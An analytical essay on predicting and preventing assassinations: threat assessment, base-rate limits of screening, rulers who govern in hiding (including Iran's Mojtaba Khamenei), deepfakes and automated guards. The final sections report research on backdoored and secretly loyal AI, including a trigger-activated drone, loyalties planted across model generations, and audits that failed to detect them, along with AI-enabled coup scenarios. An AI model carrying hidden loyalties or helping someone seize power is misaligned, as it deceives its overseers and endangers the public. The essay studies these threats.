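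Investigators once hoped to recognise assassins by comparing suspects with a profile, a composite description of earlier attackers. In *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues describe the profile most widely accepted in the early 1970s. According to this profile, a president's attacker would be a slightly built, foreign-born man between 20 and 40, an unemployed loner with delusions of grandeur or persecution. Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Gerald Ford in San Francisco in September 1975, did not fit it. She was a stocky American accountant in her mid-forties with a son and no history of delusions.

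Moore's behaviour had been more revealing than her description. Police had taken a gun from her the day before the attack, and Secret Service agents had questioned her and let her go. Profiles also flag too many harmless people, because thousands fit them and almost none will attack anyone.

Threat assessment starts from something a particular person has done, such as turning up repeatedly at an official's home. Investigators interview the person and check the account against records and what relatives and colleagues recall, to judge whether the person is moving from thinking about an attack towards planning one. If so, they try to intervene, with measures ranging from regular visits or psychiatric treatment to arrest.

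### The Exceptional Case Study Project

This approach grew out of a Secret Service study, the Exceptional Case Study Project. In *Assassination in the United States*, Fein and Vossekuil (1999) examined all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or approached one intending to attack, from 1949 to 1996. Their targets included politicians, judges, business executives and celebrities. Forty-three of the 83 carried out an attack, and 67 acted alone.

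The attackers described in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (2000), a police guide by Fein and Vossekuil, fitted no single profile. They were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college, and few had ever been arrested for violence. But nearly all had behaved in ways that somebody might have noticed. The idea of attacking developed over weeks, months or years, and most took practical steps to prepare. More than half had suffered a serious loss or setback in the previous year. Few had purely political motives, and one said of the politician he was accused of trying to kill, "I would have voted for him". Many considered several targets.

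None of the 43 attackers had sent a direct threat to the target beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 had directly threatened the target or the police. But two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, often to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

This does not mean that threats are harmless. Police respond to threats, so they may have stopped some people who made them before those people could enter the study. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) warns against assuming that people who make threats never attack, or that people who make none pose no risk.

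The project also had no comparison group. Many people lose a job or a marriage every year, and the study can't show how much such a loss raises the chance of an attack. An investigator can use its findings to decide what to ask about somebody who has already caused concern, but not to find that person in the general population.

Some of the findings may also date quickly. A later study found 56 attacks on American public figures between 1995 and 2015. *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, which one of the study's researchers wrote for the security company Ontic, reported that hardly any attackers wanted fame, a major motive in the earlier cases.

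### Fixation and untreated illness

Fein and Vossekuil concluded that mental illness rarely played a key role in assassination. James, Mullen and colleagues, a group of mostly British and Australian psychiatrists, disagreed. In *The role of mental disorder in attacks on European politicians 1990–2004* (2007), they studied 24 attacks by individuals on elected politicians in Western Europe. Ten of the attackers were psychotic (out of touch with reality), nine had political motives and four were drunk. Mentally disordered attackers caused most of the deaths and serious injuries.

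About half the attackers were fixated, meaning they pursued a person or cause obsessively and to an irrational degree. Many had shown obvious signs of disturbance for years, through deluded letters, lawsuits and posters. Attackers with political motives gave little or no warning. As in the American study, nobody seems to have directly threatened the person they eventually attacked.

Attacks on the British royal family show a similar pattern. William Gladstone was exaggerating when he told Queen Victoria that foreign assassins had political motives while the English ones were all madmen. But of the 23 people who attacked British monarchs or their close relatives between 1778 and 1994, at least 11 were psychotic and nine had stalked their victims. In *Abnormal Attentions Toward The British Royal Family*, James, Meloy and colleagues analysed police files on people with an unhealthy interest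 in the royal family and found that those who tried to approach the family were more likely to be seriously mentally ill than those who only wrote.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to use them. Forty-three per cent of the people in the American study had a history of delusional ideas, while only about 0.4% of the general population has a psychotic illness at any one time. Illness is therefore far more common among attackers, but in a country with 50 million adults and ten would-be attackers, about 200,000 people would be psychotic and only about four of them would be planning an attack. Knowing that a patient is ill is almost no help in judging whether that patient is dangerous, but treating people who are both ill and fixated might still prevent some attacks.

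The European study left out terrorist groups. The Basque separatist group ETA alone killed 11 politicians after 1990, more than twice the number of fatal attacks in the study. An autocrat may also have many sane enemies with no lawful way to remove him, so a method designed to find disturbed loners would probably protect him less well than it protects a European minister.

### Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre

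The psychiatrists' research led Britain to set up the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC) in 2006, where police officers and mental health staff work in the same office. *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre* (James, Farnham and Wilson, 2014) explains how FTAC operates. Staff who handle letters to politicians and the royal family use a checklist to decide which cases to refer. A detective and a psychiatric nurse assess each case and rate the level of concern as low, moderate or high. If necessary, they alert the person's doctor or local mental health service, because FTAC does not treat or detain anyone itself.

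FTAC aims to prevent attacks without predicting who would commit them. Doctors can't tell which smoker will have a heart attack, but if they help a large group of smokers quit, fewer of them will have heart attacks. Similarly, FTAC tries to get treatment for everyone in a high-risk group, most of whom would never have attacked anybody.

Of 100 consecutive people whom FTAC rated as moderate or high concern, 81 had already been psychiatric patients. After FTAC intervened, hospitals admitted 57 and community teams took on another 26. FTAC later downgraded 80 of the cases to low concern. This is good evidence that the centre gets ill people into care, but much weaker evidence that it prevents assassinations, because the study had no comparison group and the 100 people might never have attacked anyone even without intervention.

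The centre also has to turn cases away. Farnham (2026), one of its psychiatrists, gave evidence to the public inquiry into the Nottingham attacks. In 2021 FTAC received a report about a man who had travelled a long way and asked officers to arrest him. It logged the report but took no action, because he showed no obvious symptoms and did not seem fixated. Two years later he killed three people there, none of them public figures. Farnham told the inquiry that nobody can accurately predict serious violence by an individual, because any attempt produces so many false alarms.

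### TRAP-18

The best-studied checklist for ideological attackers is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed. Eight of its 18 items are warning behaviours that may mean an attack is close. They include preparing for an attack, fixation, identifying with earlier attackers, telling a third party about the plan, and coming to see violence as the only option left. The other ten are longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance combined with moral outrage. Assessors use the protocol to help decide how urgently to act, not to calculate the probability of an attack.

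Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies published through 2021 on TRAP-18 and five similar tools. TRAP-18 distinguished attackers from other people fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. But the results varied widely, and the plausible range for the average was 0.35 to 0.77.

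All 20 studies assessed people after it was known whether they had become violent. This can make a checklist look more accurate than it is, because journalists and police investigate an attacker's past much more thoroughly than that of an angry person who never attacked anyone. Trained researchers usually agreed on how to score a case, but agreement was considerably worse in one of the two studies of practitioners in the field.

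If half the people in a study were attackers, a correlation of 0.62 would be roughly equivalent to classifying 81% of each group correctly. That could help an investigator decide which of two worrying cases to visit first. But a tool with that accuracy would wrongly flag about 9.5 million people in a country of 50 million adults.

### The base-rate problem

Even a much better tool would have trouble searching a whole population. Suppose that ten of the 50 million adults are would-be attackers, and that a screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It produces nine true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

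9 ÷ (9 + 50,000) = 0.018%

or about one in 5,600. For half the alarms to be true, the screen could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 5.6 million.

The result changes a great deal if police screen only people who have already been reported. The Metropolitan Police (2025) said in reply to a freedom of information request that FTAC had received referrals about 1,875 people in fourteen months. Suppose the invented country has 2,000 such reports a year, and they include five of the ten attackers. That share is close to the one in the European study, where 11 of the 24 attackers had shown warning behaviour.

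| People screened | Attackers among them | Innocent people wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million adults | 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 2,000 reported people | 5 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 2,000 reported people | 5 | 10% | 4.5 | 200 | 1 in 45 |

The middle row is too optimistic because many reported people have written furious or deluded letters, so they are harder to tell apart from attackers than ordinary citizens are. The last row is more realistic. Most of its alarms are still false, but a specialist team can look into about 200 cases a year. FTAC took on 973 in the twenty months to September 2025 and rated only 20 as high concern.

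Most of the improvement comes from the relatives, colleagues and office staff whose reports narrowed the search from one attacker in five million people to one in 400 before anyone applied the screen. But this method misses the five attackers whom nobody reported.

### What AI adds

AI could reduce that problem by reading far more material than people can. Politicians and the royal family in Britain receive tens of thousands of bizarre messages a year, and FTAC relies on office staff to filter them because it would otherwise be swamped. A language model could read every message and link it to police reports and to the writer's other messages, including those sent to other offices, which would help because attackers often change targets. It might also have helped before the attacks in Dallas and Butler, when one agency held information that another needed. *Ethical and legal considerations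 of artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 plan for a review of AI in psychiatric risk assessment, suggests that the technology's greatest advantage may be its ability to analyse very large records.

It is much less clear how accurately AI can identify attackers, because the published tests cover only related tasks. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) tested whether open-source models could recognise writing that suggests harm to the writer or others. A model could do this perfectly and still miss most assassins, who rarely send threats. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on suicide, partner violence and substance misuse.

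Other tests compare AI with human experts. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* compared them using a standard checklist for violent offenders, and *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared them on suicide risk. Close agreement would mean that a machine could do the experts' work quickly and on a huge scale, but not that either could tell who will attack a public figure, since the experts' own tools for violent extremism had not been shown to predict who will attack.

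Attackers are also too rare for a convincing test. If a system caught nine attackers in a test on ten known ones, its true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 55% to nearly 100%. A language model's training data probably includes the famous cases, so a test on past assassins would partly measure what the model had memorized.

Companies that sell detection software may quote a single accuracy figure, which means very little here because a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99998% of the adults in the example. A buyer would need to know how many attackers the system misses, how many innocent people it flags, and whom the company tested it on.

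Better models will probably reduce both kinds of error, but some of the evidence they need may not be in any message. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) cautions that earlier work often overlooked how poorly language models interpret offline context and the nuances of talk about conflict. Some attackers also have not yet chosen a victim when messages are screened. The man who killed the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003 came across her by chance in a department store 14 minutes before attacking her.

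### Why an autocrat can use a worse system

A democracy that locked up 50,000 people to stop nine would have to answer to courts, newspapers and voters. An autocrat might be willing to detain one adult in a thousand, and he wouldn't need to know which nine of the prisoners were dangerous. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of the population instead of 0.1%, he could detain half a million people and still remove the same nine attackers. He could also watch everyone on the list, which AI has made much less expensive.

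The invented ruler faces a yearly assassination risk of 0.4% from outsiders and 0.2% from insiders. Stopping nine in ten of the outsiders who would otherwise have succeeded lowers his total yearly risk from 0.6% to 0.24%. Over twenty years, his risk falls from 11% to about 5%, and most of what remains comes from insiders.

Mass detention also makes enemies. Suppose that each of the 50,000 innocent prisoners has ten close friends and relatives, and that anger makes them a hundred times as likely as other adults to become attackers. These 500,000 people would produce ten new attackers, as many as the ruler faced at first. If a second round of screening caught nine of them, two attackers would remain free, including the one missed in the first round. Even a strong backlash might therefore leave the ruler safer, unless the prisoners' relatives included his own officers and guards.

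Democracies also detain some of the people they flag, as FTAC's hospital admissions show. But doctors outside the police decide each case, and the patient may benefit from treatment even if he was never dangerous. Without independent doctors, a ruler can use the same method against his critics. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some dissidents with delusions about reforming society and confined them in hospitals.

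### Insiders, silence and flattery

Screening works worst against the people closest to the ruler. Bodyguards study a leader's movements and carry guns near him every day, so behavior that would draw attention to a stranger looks normal in them. Indira Gandhi's killers gained their strongest motive after joining her guard. In South Korea, Park Chung-hee's killer ran the intelligence agency that should have been looking for plots.

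Insiders are easier to watch because there are few of them, but the base-rate problem remains. The hypothetical ruler has 200 insiders, each with a one in 20,000 chance of trying to kill him in a given year. A screen that caught 90% of attackers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about ten innocent insiders a year, and only one alarm in roughly 1,100 would be true. He could replace ten people, but the other 190 would notice, and those who expected to be next would have the motive for killing him that Machiavelli thought most dangerous.

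Some attackers also leave little evidence of their plans. A third of the people in the American study are not known to have said or written anything that suggested an attack. If people planning attacks know that machines scan their messages, more of them may keep quiet. Those who keep quiet will find it harder to recruit accomplices, so surveillance probably works better against conspiracies than against people who act alone.

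A ruler would also find it hard to tell whether his system worked. With a 2.4% yearly chance of an attack, there is a 78% chance of ten years without one even if the system is useless. Mass detention also makes mistakes hard to detect, because an innocent prisoner looks just like an attacker whom the police stopped in time.

Analysts who depend on the ruler's favour have reasons to mislead him. An analyst may lose his job or his life if he misses an attacker but loses nothing by flagging a harmless stranger, so he flags many of them. Accusing the ruler's brother or the head of his guard is much riskier, so the analyst may leave them off the list or, if the ruler already distrusts them, invent evidence against them. The ruler then gets too many warnings about outsiders and unreliable ones about the insiders who could most easily kill him. Replacing the analysts with software would help only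 if the officials who set it up and reported its results did not have the same fears.

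## Seclusion and rule from a distance

A ruler who cannot tell which of his insiders is dangerous can stop meeting most of them. Remote rule means governing while hidden or distant, through messages, intermediaries or broadcasts. It protects a ruler from people who don't know where he is or can't get near him. But he sees less of his government, others have more reason to doubt his orders, and he depends on whoever carries messages in and out.

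Seclusion seems to be a good way for a ruler to stay alive. Suppose the invented ruler, whose yearly risk of assassination is 0.4% from outsiders and 0.2% from insiders, goes into hiding with 20 of his 200 insiders, and that this prevents nine in ten killings by outsiders. If his companions are no more dangerous than before, his yearly risk falls from 0.6% to 0.06%. They probably are more dangerous, since each has more opportunity to kill him and might hope to govern in his name. But each would have to become more than 28 times as dangerous for hiding to increase his risk.

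Seclusion usually does more harm to a ruler's power than to anything else. A companion who controls what the ruler reads and what everyone else hears from him may not need to kill him to take that power.

### Location, condition and identity

A hidden ruler may conceal his location or whether he is alive or fit to govern, or he may let someone else act on his behalf or impersonate him. These practices often occur together, but they protect different people.

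A ruler can protect himself by concealing his location, and he can keep control of the government because he can still summon and question officials. Concealing his condition mostly protects the people around him, and only them if he is dead. They may fear that rivals will act against them if the ruler seems weak.

A proxy governs on the ruler's behalf, with or without his knowledge, while a double pretends to be him. A double can draw an attack away from the ruler, but might also replace him. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how an impostor took the Persian throne in 522 BC by posing as Smerdis, a prince whom the previous king had secretly murdered. The impostor never left the palace and never received the Persian nobles. One of them, Otanes, grew suspicious and asked his daughter, one of the king's wives, to find out who her husband was. Seven nobles then killed the impostor. Many historians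 suspect that the dead man was the real prince, and that Darius, one of the seven and the next king, invented the impostor to excuse a murder. A king whom the nobles had met regularly would have been much harder to pass off as a fraud.

### From Qin to Kandahar

Qin Shi Huang, the first emperor of China, survived several attempts on his life. According to the historian Sima Qian, however, he began hiding because a magician told him in 212 BC that he might obtain the drug of immortality if nobody knew where he was staying. The emperor joined his palaces with covered roads and made revealing his whereabouts a capital crime. One day he complained in private that his chancellor, Li Si, travelled with too many carriages, and Li Si soon reduced their number. The emperor realised that somebody had repeated his remark. When nobody confessed, he executed everyone who had been with him.

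The First Emperor of Qin died on a journey in 210 BC. His chancellor, Li Si, feared a struggle for the throne and kept the death secret. Officials continued to deliver reports and meals to the emperor's closed carriage, where a eunuch approved the reports. Carts of fish disguised the smell of the body. Li Si, the younger prince Huhai and the eunuch Zhao Gao, who kept the imperial seal, then forged an order telling the emperor's eldest son, Fusu, to kill himself. A general urged Fusu to ask for confirmation first, but Fusu would not question his father's command and killed himself.

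The forgery may be a legend, since Sima Qian wrote roughly a century later and, in a bamboo manuscript at Peking University, the dying emperor approves Huhai as his heir. In Sima Qian's account, Zhao Gao next persuaded Huhai to stay deep inside the palace, where Zhao Gao decided who could see him. In 207 BC, Zhao Gao forced Huhai to commit suicide.

The Roman emperor Tiberius left Rome in AD 26, soon settled openly on the island of Capri, and never returned to the city. The historian Tacitus wrote that Sejanus, the prefect of the Praetorian Guard, had encouraged the move so that he could control access to the emperor and handle most of his letters. With Tiberius away, Sejanus helped ruin several members of the imperial family who stood in his way.

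In 31 Tiberius turned against Sejanus, reportedly after his sister-in-law Antonia got a warning to Capri through her own servant. Tiberius secretly appointed a new prefect, Macro, and sent him to Rome with a long letter for the Senate. Sejanus went to hear it expecting a promotion. The letter ended with an order for his arrest, and the Senate had him put to death that day. Tiberius recovered his power because he had a second way of receiving messages and the senators still obeyed his letters. But he now depended on Macro, whom Tacitus accuses of having Tiberius smothered six years later.

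Mullah Omar, the founder of the Taliban, went into hiding after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The United States offered $10 million for information about him but never found him. He died in April 2013, apparently of an illness, and the Taliban concealed his death until July 2015. Statements continued to appear in his name, including one that month supporting peace talks. His deputy, Akhtar Mansour, knew Omar was dead and ran the movement.

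When news of Omar's death came out, the talks stopped and some commanders refused to accept Mansour as leader. The journalist Bette Dam, who spent years investigating Omar's life, concluded that he had given up day-to-day control as early as 2001. If she is right, hiding kept him alive but left him with little power beyond the influence of his name, which others used for two years after he died.

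Hibatullah Akhundzada, who has led the Taliban since 2016, is a strong counterexample. After the movement retook Kabul in 2021, he stayed hundreds of kilometres away in Kandahar and rarely appeared in public, but his orders still prevailed. The education ministry had promised to reopen girls' secondary schools in March 2022, but the leadership in Kandahar reversed the decision on the morning lessons were due to start. Akhundzada summoned ministers and governors to Kandahar and surrounded himself with loyal clerics. He may have lost so little power because he hid much less from his officials than from the public.

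### Mojtaba Khamenei

Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has hidden from nearly everyone. The strike that killed his father also wounded him, and he became leader on 8 March 2026 with the backing of the Revolutionary Guards. He missed his father's funeral in July and, according to The Straits Times' *How the absence of Iran’s new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026), did not send even a written message to the main ceremonies. By late August, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran’s supreme leader remains invisible 6 months into an existential war* (2026), a republished Reuters report, Iranians had not seen a photograph or heard a recording of him since his appointment. They knew him only from a handful of written statements that newsreaders read aloud.

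Officials mostly cite security. One told Reuters that only a few people still met Khamenei in person, and that the government published no details about him because they might help the United States target him. APA's *Senior Iranian official* quotes another official ruling out any public appearance while the war lasts.

Other sources point to his injuries. Senior figures in Iran told Reuters that the strike had disfigured his face. The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026) mentions reports of severe burns and leg wounds, which Iranian authorities call superficial. Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026) reports that Israeli officials also think he is alive but badly wounded.

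Both explanations could be true, but neither accounts for everything. A disfigured face would explain the missing photographs but not the missing voice recordings, unless the wounds also affected his speech. Danger would explain his absence from the funeral. The South China Morning Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei’s absence signals shifting role for Iran leader* (2026) lists the speaker of parliament, the chief justice and Khamenei's eldest brother among the mourners at the burial, but Khamenei was a more valuable target than any of them. A written message, however, seems less likely to have endangered him.

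Even Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, seems to have had doubts. He said he had met Khamenei in May, and i24NEWS's *Iranian President could not confirm identity of Supreme Leader during secret meeting* (2026) notes that public accounts said the meeting lasted two and a half hours. Iran International, an opposition outlet, later reported that Pezeshkian had spent only minutes in a dark car beside a man he could not see. The National's *Supreme leader with no supreme power* (2026) could not confirm that report.

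The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian leadership divided as hard-liners sabotage negotiations* summarises a different account, published by The New York Times, in which Pezeshkian was in an ambulance with blacked-out windows, speaking by video link to someone who claimed to be passing on Khamenei's words. At least one account must be wrong about the basic facts, but in both the president was unsure whether he had dealt with Khamenei at all. Pezeshkian has said otherwise in public. He called communication with the leader "very difficult" in early August, but on 10 August he announced that they had just met for seven hours.

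The secrecy has made Iran harder to govern. The National's sources said negotiators could not agree among themselves and had to seek approval from several bodies. Mediators flew to Tehran with paper notes because the government was limiting its use of the internet for fear of Israeli and American spies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that supporters and opponents of a deal with Washington both claimed to have Khamenei's backing. One message in his name approved an agreement but added that he held a different opinion "on principle", and hardliners used those words to attack the agreement. If Khamenei had been accessible, he could have told both camps what he meant.

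In July Iranian forces fired on three commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The New York Times reported that they did so without authorisation from the president, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards or the Supreme National Security Council. Iranian officials attributed the decision to Hossein Taeb, a cleric and former intelligence chief of the Guards who had helped make Khamenei leader. Khamenei later put him in charge of the Basij, a volunteer militia.

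Other hardliners have gained too. In early August Khamenei appointed a new group of military commanders, whom the Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) places at the centre of Iranian decision-making. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether he is building his own team or the Guards are promoting one another in his name.

His apparent weakness may have causes other than hiding. Khamenei took office without his father's political standing or strong religious credentials, and the war killed many senior commanders and pushed authority down to local ones. Senior sources, however, insisted to Reuters that he was making the final decision on every important question. If they are right, he is governing much as Akhundzada does, though he receives fewer visitors.

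On 25 October the judiciary said its chief had met Khamenei, according to Israel National News' *Iran reports meeting with Mojtaba Khamenei amid questions over his whereabouts* (2026). On 2 December an influential society of clerics in Qom declared Khamenei a *marja*, a religious authority of the highest rank, whose rulings believers may choose to follow. Stephen N R, in *Unseen for nine months*, reported the next day that there was still no new photo or recording of him, and that the declaration provided no fresh evidence about his circumstances. His formal standing had risen since March, but the public had no more proof than before that he was making the decisions.

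### What AI could do for a hidden ruler

AI could reduce a hidden ruler's dependence on the people who tell him what is happening. Sejanus gained much of his power by handling the emperor's letters. A language model could read every provincial report, compare it with tax records and intercepted messages, and point out contradictions. The ruler could question the model instead of a minister, then use it to check whether officials had carried out his orders. Existing models can do much of this reading, but there is no public evidence that any hidden ruler governs this way.

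One obstacle, suggested by Iran's return to paper, is that a constant flow of data to a hiding place could help a capable foreign service find it. A ruler could run the model on computers with no outside connection, but then somebody would have to bring in the documents and could leave some out. AI can more easily replace the people who summarise reports than those who carry them. The model also needs technicians, and one who could secretly alter its output would have much the same power as Zhao Gao.

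AI can also give an absent leader a public presence. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, broadcast a speech in an AI imitation of his voice, based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. The party disclosed that the voice was artificial. A hidden ruler could in future appear on television every day, looking healthy whatever his injuries, and hold separate conversations with thousands of officials. Iran's government has not tried even a short broadcast of this kind. It may fear that Iranians would dismiss any new video as a fake, or that exposure would do more damage than silence.

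### Proof of life

People can already disbelieve a real video. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad. His government released a New Year's address in which he looked stiff and strange, and critics called it a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation. A week later soldiers tried to seize power, and their leader said the address had deepened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. The coup failed within hours. Forensic analysis never showed that the video had been altered, and Bongo later returned to public life.

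Better fakes will make such doubts more reasonable. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that his hidden leader is alive and governing. A living leader would release a video 60% of the time. Courtiers hiding his death would release a convincing fake 1% of the time if fakes were hard to make, and 50% if they were easy. The table gives the chance that the leader is alive after the official sees a video, or after he waits for one and none appears.

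| | A video appears | No video appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes are difficult | 99.6% | 62% |
| Fakes are easy | 83% | 76% |

When videos are easy to fake, a video does little to convince an official that the ruler is alive, even when he is. But the ruler's silence also becomes less suspicious, because courtiers hiding his death or incapacity could have released a fake. Khamenei's silence is therefore weaker evidence that he is dead or incapacitated than the same silence would have been thirty years ago.

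Courtiers such as Zhao Gao and Mansour have ruled in a dead leader's name, and AI might let others do so for longer. A model trained on a ruler's letters and decisions could answer new questions in his manner, and an AI-generated likeness of Smerdis could have appeared on a screen to every Persian noble. No court is publicly known to have done this, although a successful deception would remain secret.

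Cryptography offers a partial defence. A ruler could sign each order with a secret digital key, and anyone who received it could check that it came from the holder of the key. This would stop most forgers, but it would not have saved Fusu if Zhao Gao had kept the key along with the seal. A signature also cannot show that the ruler is alive, or that he signed freely.

The best evidence would still be an in-person meeting between the ruler and several people who distrust one another, since rivals are unlikely to agree on the same lie. In Iran, the president and the hardliners would have to see Khamenei together, but each additional visitor adds to the risk that someone reveals where he is.

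## Automated guards

A ruler who goes into hiding still takes armed people with him, and any of them could kill him. Cassius Chaerea killed Caligula after months of insults, and Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her over an attack on a temple. Machines might remove this danger, because a machine has no grievance, faith, ambition or conscience unless somebody gives it one, on purpose or by mistake.

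### Loyalty without consent

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest version of this argument. If AI surpassed human experts and could control robots as capable as soldiers, it could replace the soldiers, officials and workers a leader now depends on, and be "singularly loyal" to him. After taking power, the leader could replace even his closest allies.

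Automated guards would also be cheap. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robot guards also would not need the bonus that the Praetorian Guard expected from each new emperor.

Forethought stresses that all this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025. It does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since people will press for systems that obey the law. But a head of state has real authority to demand obedience, it is hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order, and governments skip safeguards in a crisis. Loyalty to the ruler is especially easy to justify in bodyguards, because nobody finds it odd that a president's guards should put the president first. Forethought warns that a head of state could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard and later use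 it to seize power.

Jason Jordan argued in *The Deepest Check to Despotism* (2014) that the deepest check on a despot is the conscience of his soldiers. In his view, kings hired Swiss guards, Janissaries and other outsiders to escape that check, and an army of machines would free rulers from it entirely. The Libertarian Institute's *Be Grateful That We Still Have Memorial Day* (2017) similarly credited soldiers' unwillingness to fight with the success of peaceful movements from England's Glorious Revolution to the fall of the Soviet Union.

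Soldiers who abandon a ruler, as Ceaușescu's did, may act partly from conscience and partly to protect themselves. Machines with neither motive would remove both checks on the ruler.

Human guards may also fire into a crowd out of panic or revenge, which a robot would not do. In a 2007 paper quoted by Georgia Tech, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said he was convinced that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, partly because they can follow rules of engagement to the letter. But this protects the crowd only if the rules forbid firing, and a despot may write the rules.

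Jordan thought that no state would permit fully autonomous military robots, because its leaders would fear "what they might not do". A machine that can decide when to shoot might also decide not to. On this view, a despot wants a machine that aims very well but has no judgement, so a person has to decide when it shoots.

### What robots do in late 2026

The robots that now help to guard leaders do little without people. In late 2024 the US Secret Service used four-legged Spot robots, made by Boston Dynamics, to patrol Donald Trump's Florida home. According to the BBC's *‘Do not pet’*, the robots were unarmed and either followed a preprogrammed route or were steered by a person. In NewsNation's *Robotic dogs are patrolling Mar-a-Lago to help protect Trump, Secret Service confirms*, a spokesman said they had surveillance equipment and sensors that "support our protective operations".

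The Service's use of AI software follows the same pattern. Its chief AI officer, Chris Kraft, said in October 2026 that AI could help staff investigate and monitor threats and find connections between scattered information (Graham, 2026, *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says*).

Other agencies describe their robots in similar terms. *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that four robot dogs helped to protect World Cup sites in the summer of 2026. When the US immigration agency ICE announced plans to buy robot dogs, a spokesperson said they would not replace officers or their judgement.

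China is trying out humanoid robots in public. In Shenzhen they whistle and gesture at people in traffic, freeing police for more complex work, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Business Today's *China to deploy humanoid robots for border security* (2025) described a $37 million contract to test robots for crowd control and guidance near the border with Vietnam. At a Beijing conference in 2026, firms showed humanoids designed for military and police use, including riot control, according to the OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026). The robots shown there may be far from able to control a real riot.

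South Korea tested armed sentry robots on its border with the North around 2010, and the manufacturer said they could not fire without a human decision. No leader is publicly known to rely on machines that fire without human approval, although a secretive government might not announce it.

### From the palace to the control room

Even a perfectly obedient automated guard depends on people. Engineers design it and train its software, a supplier sends updates, technicians repair it, and an operator in a control room tells it whom to admit and whom to treat as a threat. Each of them has part of a bodyguard's power over the ruler's life, though some may never have met him.

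The invented ruler faces a yearly risk of 0.2% from 200 insiders. Suppose he replaces 120 of them, all guards, with machines that need 30 technicians and operators. His insider risk falls to 0.11% if each new insider is as dangerous as an old one, but stays at 0.2% if each is four times as dangerous.

One reason to expect a figure higher than one is that a bodyguard who turns on the ruler has to get past the other bodyguards, whereas an engineer who alters the software may alter every machine at once. But people who work far from the palace have fewer chances to suffer the personal humiliations that drove Chaerea to kill Caligula, though they can still hate what the ruler does to the country.

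A guard that obeys only the ruler must be able to recognise him. Anyone who can pass for him, or change the record of what he looks and sounds like, can give the guards orders. If control of the guards passes to a named heir when the ruler dies, the heir has a new reason to want him dead. If it passes to nobody, the ruler's family and allies may face armed machines that nobody controls.

### Hidden loyalties

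A supplier might also deliver guards that only appear to be loyal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines a model as secretly loyal when somebody has deliberately caused it to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing this to the people who use or inspect it. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. The system would do its job well and pass its tests until it had a chance to help its real master.

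Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant secret loyalties in AI systems. In its scenario, a chief executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until a government buys military systems descended from them. By then, few people, if any, need to know about the plan. A ruler could inspect his new guards carefully and still be years too late, because the company's systems were secretly loyal before anyone designed the guards.

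Government officials, senior employees and foreign states could install hidden loyalties too. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider foreign states the most likely to tamper with AI, because they have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging other technologies, followed by company insiders. Banerjee and Aarne also include AI systems that have developed their own goals and might pass those goals on to the models they help train.

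One example is a military drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking, and then fails to attack. The equivalent in a palace would be an automated guard that does nothing at the critical moment. Human guards have often brought down rulers by standing aside, and an automated guard that did the same could look as though it had broken down.

Evidence so far on how well inspectors could find such a loyalty is discouraging. In April 2025 Forethought described the deception that developers could train into AI as basic and easy to discover. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained openly available models to favour a chosen party only under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic amount of access, who could only question the models and read their answers, could not tell them from normal ones. Asking a model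 directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

Inspectors do better if they can examine a model's internals. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in *Conflict of interest*, describe a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. A ruler who buys automated guards from a foreign company may, like the team that failed, only be able to question them.

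*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* offers a more hopeful view, because a secret loyalty must favour somebody, so inspectors can test whether a system treats one person differently from comparable people. A ruler could start by testing whether his guards favour his rivals or foreign enemies. But the people best placed to corrupt the guards may be people he trusts, and he might not think to test whether the guards favour them.

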